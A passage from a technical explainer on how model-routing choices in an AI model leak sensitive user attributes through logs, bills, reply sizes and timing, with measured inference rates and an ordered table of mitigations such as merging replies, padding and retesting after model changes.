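**A per-user budget** keeps each person's share of strong-model requests near one half by overriding the router when the count drifts too far. But the drift itself reveals information about the subjects a user asks about. With a tolerance of one request, 60.5% of users who frequently asked about medical subjects were at the lower limit after 20 requests, compared with 34.4% of those who never did.

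Removing the tolerance produces the exact-rate rule, which gives every user one strong-model request in each pair. The router chooses the model for the first request, and the second goes to the other model. If the router would have chosen strong, weak, weak, weak, the user gets strong, weak, weak, strong. After any even number of requests, half have gone to the strong model, so an observer can learn nothing from a monthly bill. But the detailed log still contains the router's own choice for every odd-numbered request. An observer who ignored the even-numbered requests reached an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests, about the same as with no defence.

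None of this helps with the risk flag, because fraud review is supposed to treat flagged accounts differently. With equal rates for flagged and unflagged accounts, the assistant would send 5% of requests from flagged accounts to review instead of 41%, and the review would be pointless. Equal rates are suitable unless the company wants the route to depend on the attribute, in which case it has to keep the action and can change only the reply.

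### An order of work

The order matters because each step changes the work left for the next. A company that merges its texts first may spend weeks on wording for routes that a redesign would have removed. If it pads first, it has to redo the padding whenever a text becomes longer.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Remove the dependence wherever the reply doesn't need the secret | With only the flag changed, the log shows a different customer-facing route more often than when the same request is repeated |
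| Merge the replies of routes that still depend on a secret | A text, link, button or later email appears on only one of the routes that should share it |
| Pad the replies to one size and release them at fixed times | A guesser that sees only sizes and times does better than chance |
| Retest after every change to a prompt, template or model | The last test is older than the last change, or a guesser that used to be at chance no longer is |

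The retest has to vary the secret, as in the matched runs described earlier, because there can be a leak even if the mix of replies is unchanged.

Model changes are the easiest to miss because the supplier may make them. Yang and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0 in October 2026, while Zhang and Qi used version 1.14.0 in their comparison. If an application requests a specific version, the company can test the next one before switching. If it always uses the latest, the company may learn of the change only when the replies start to differ.
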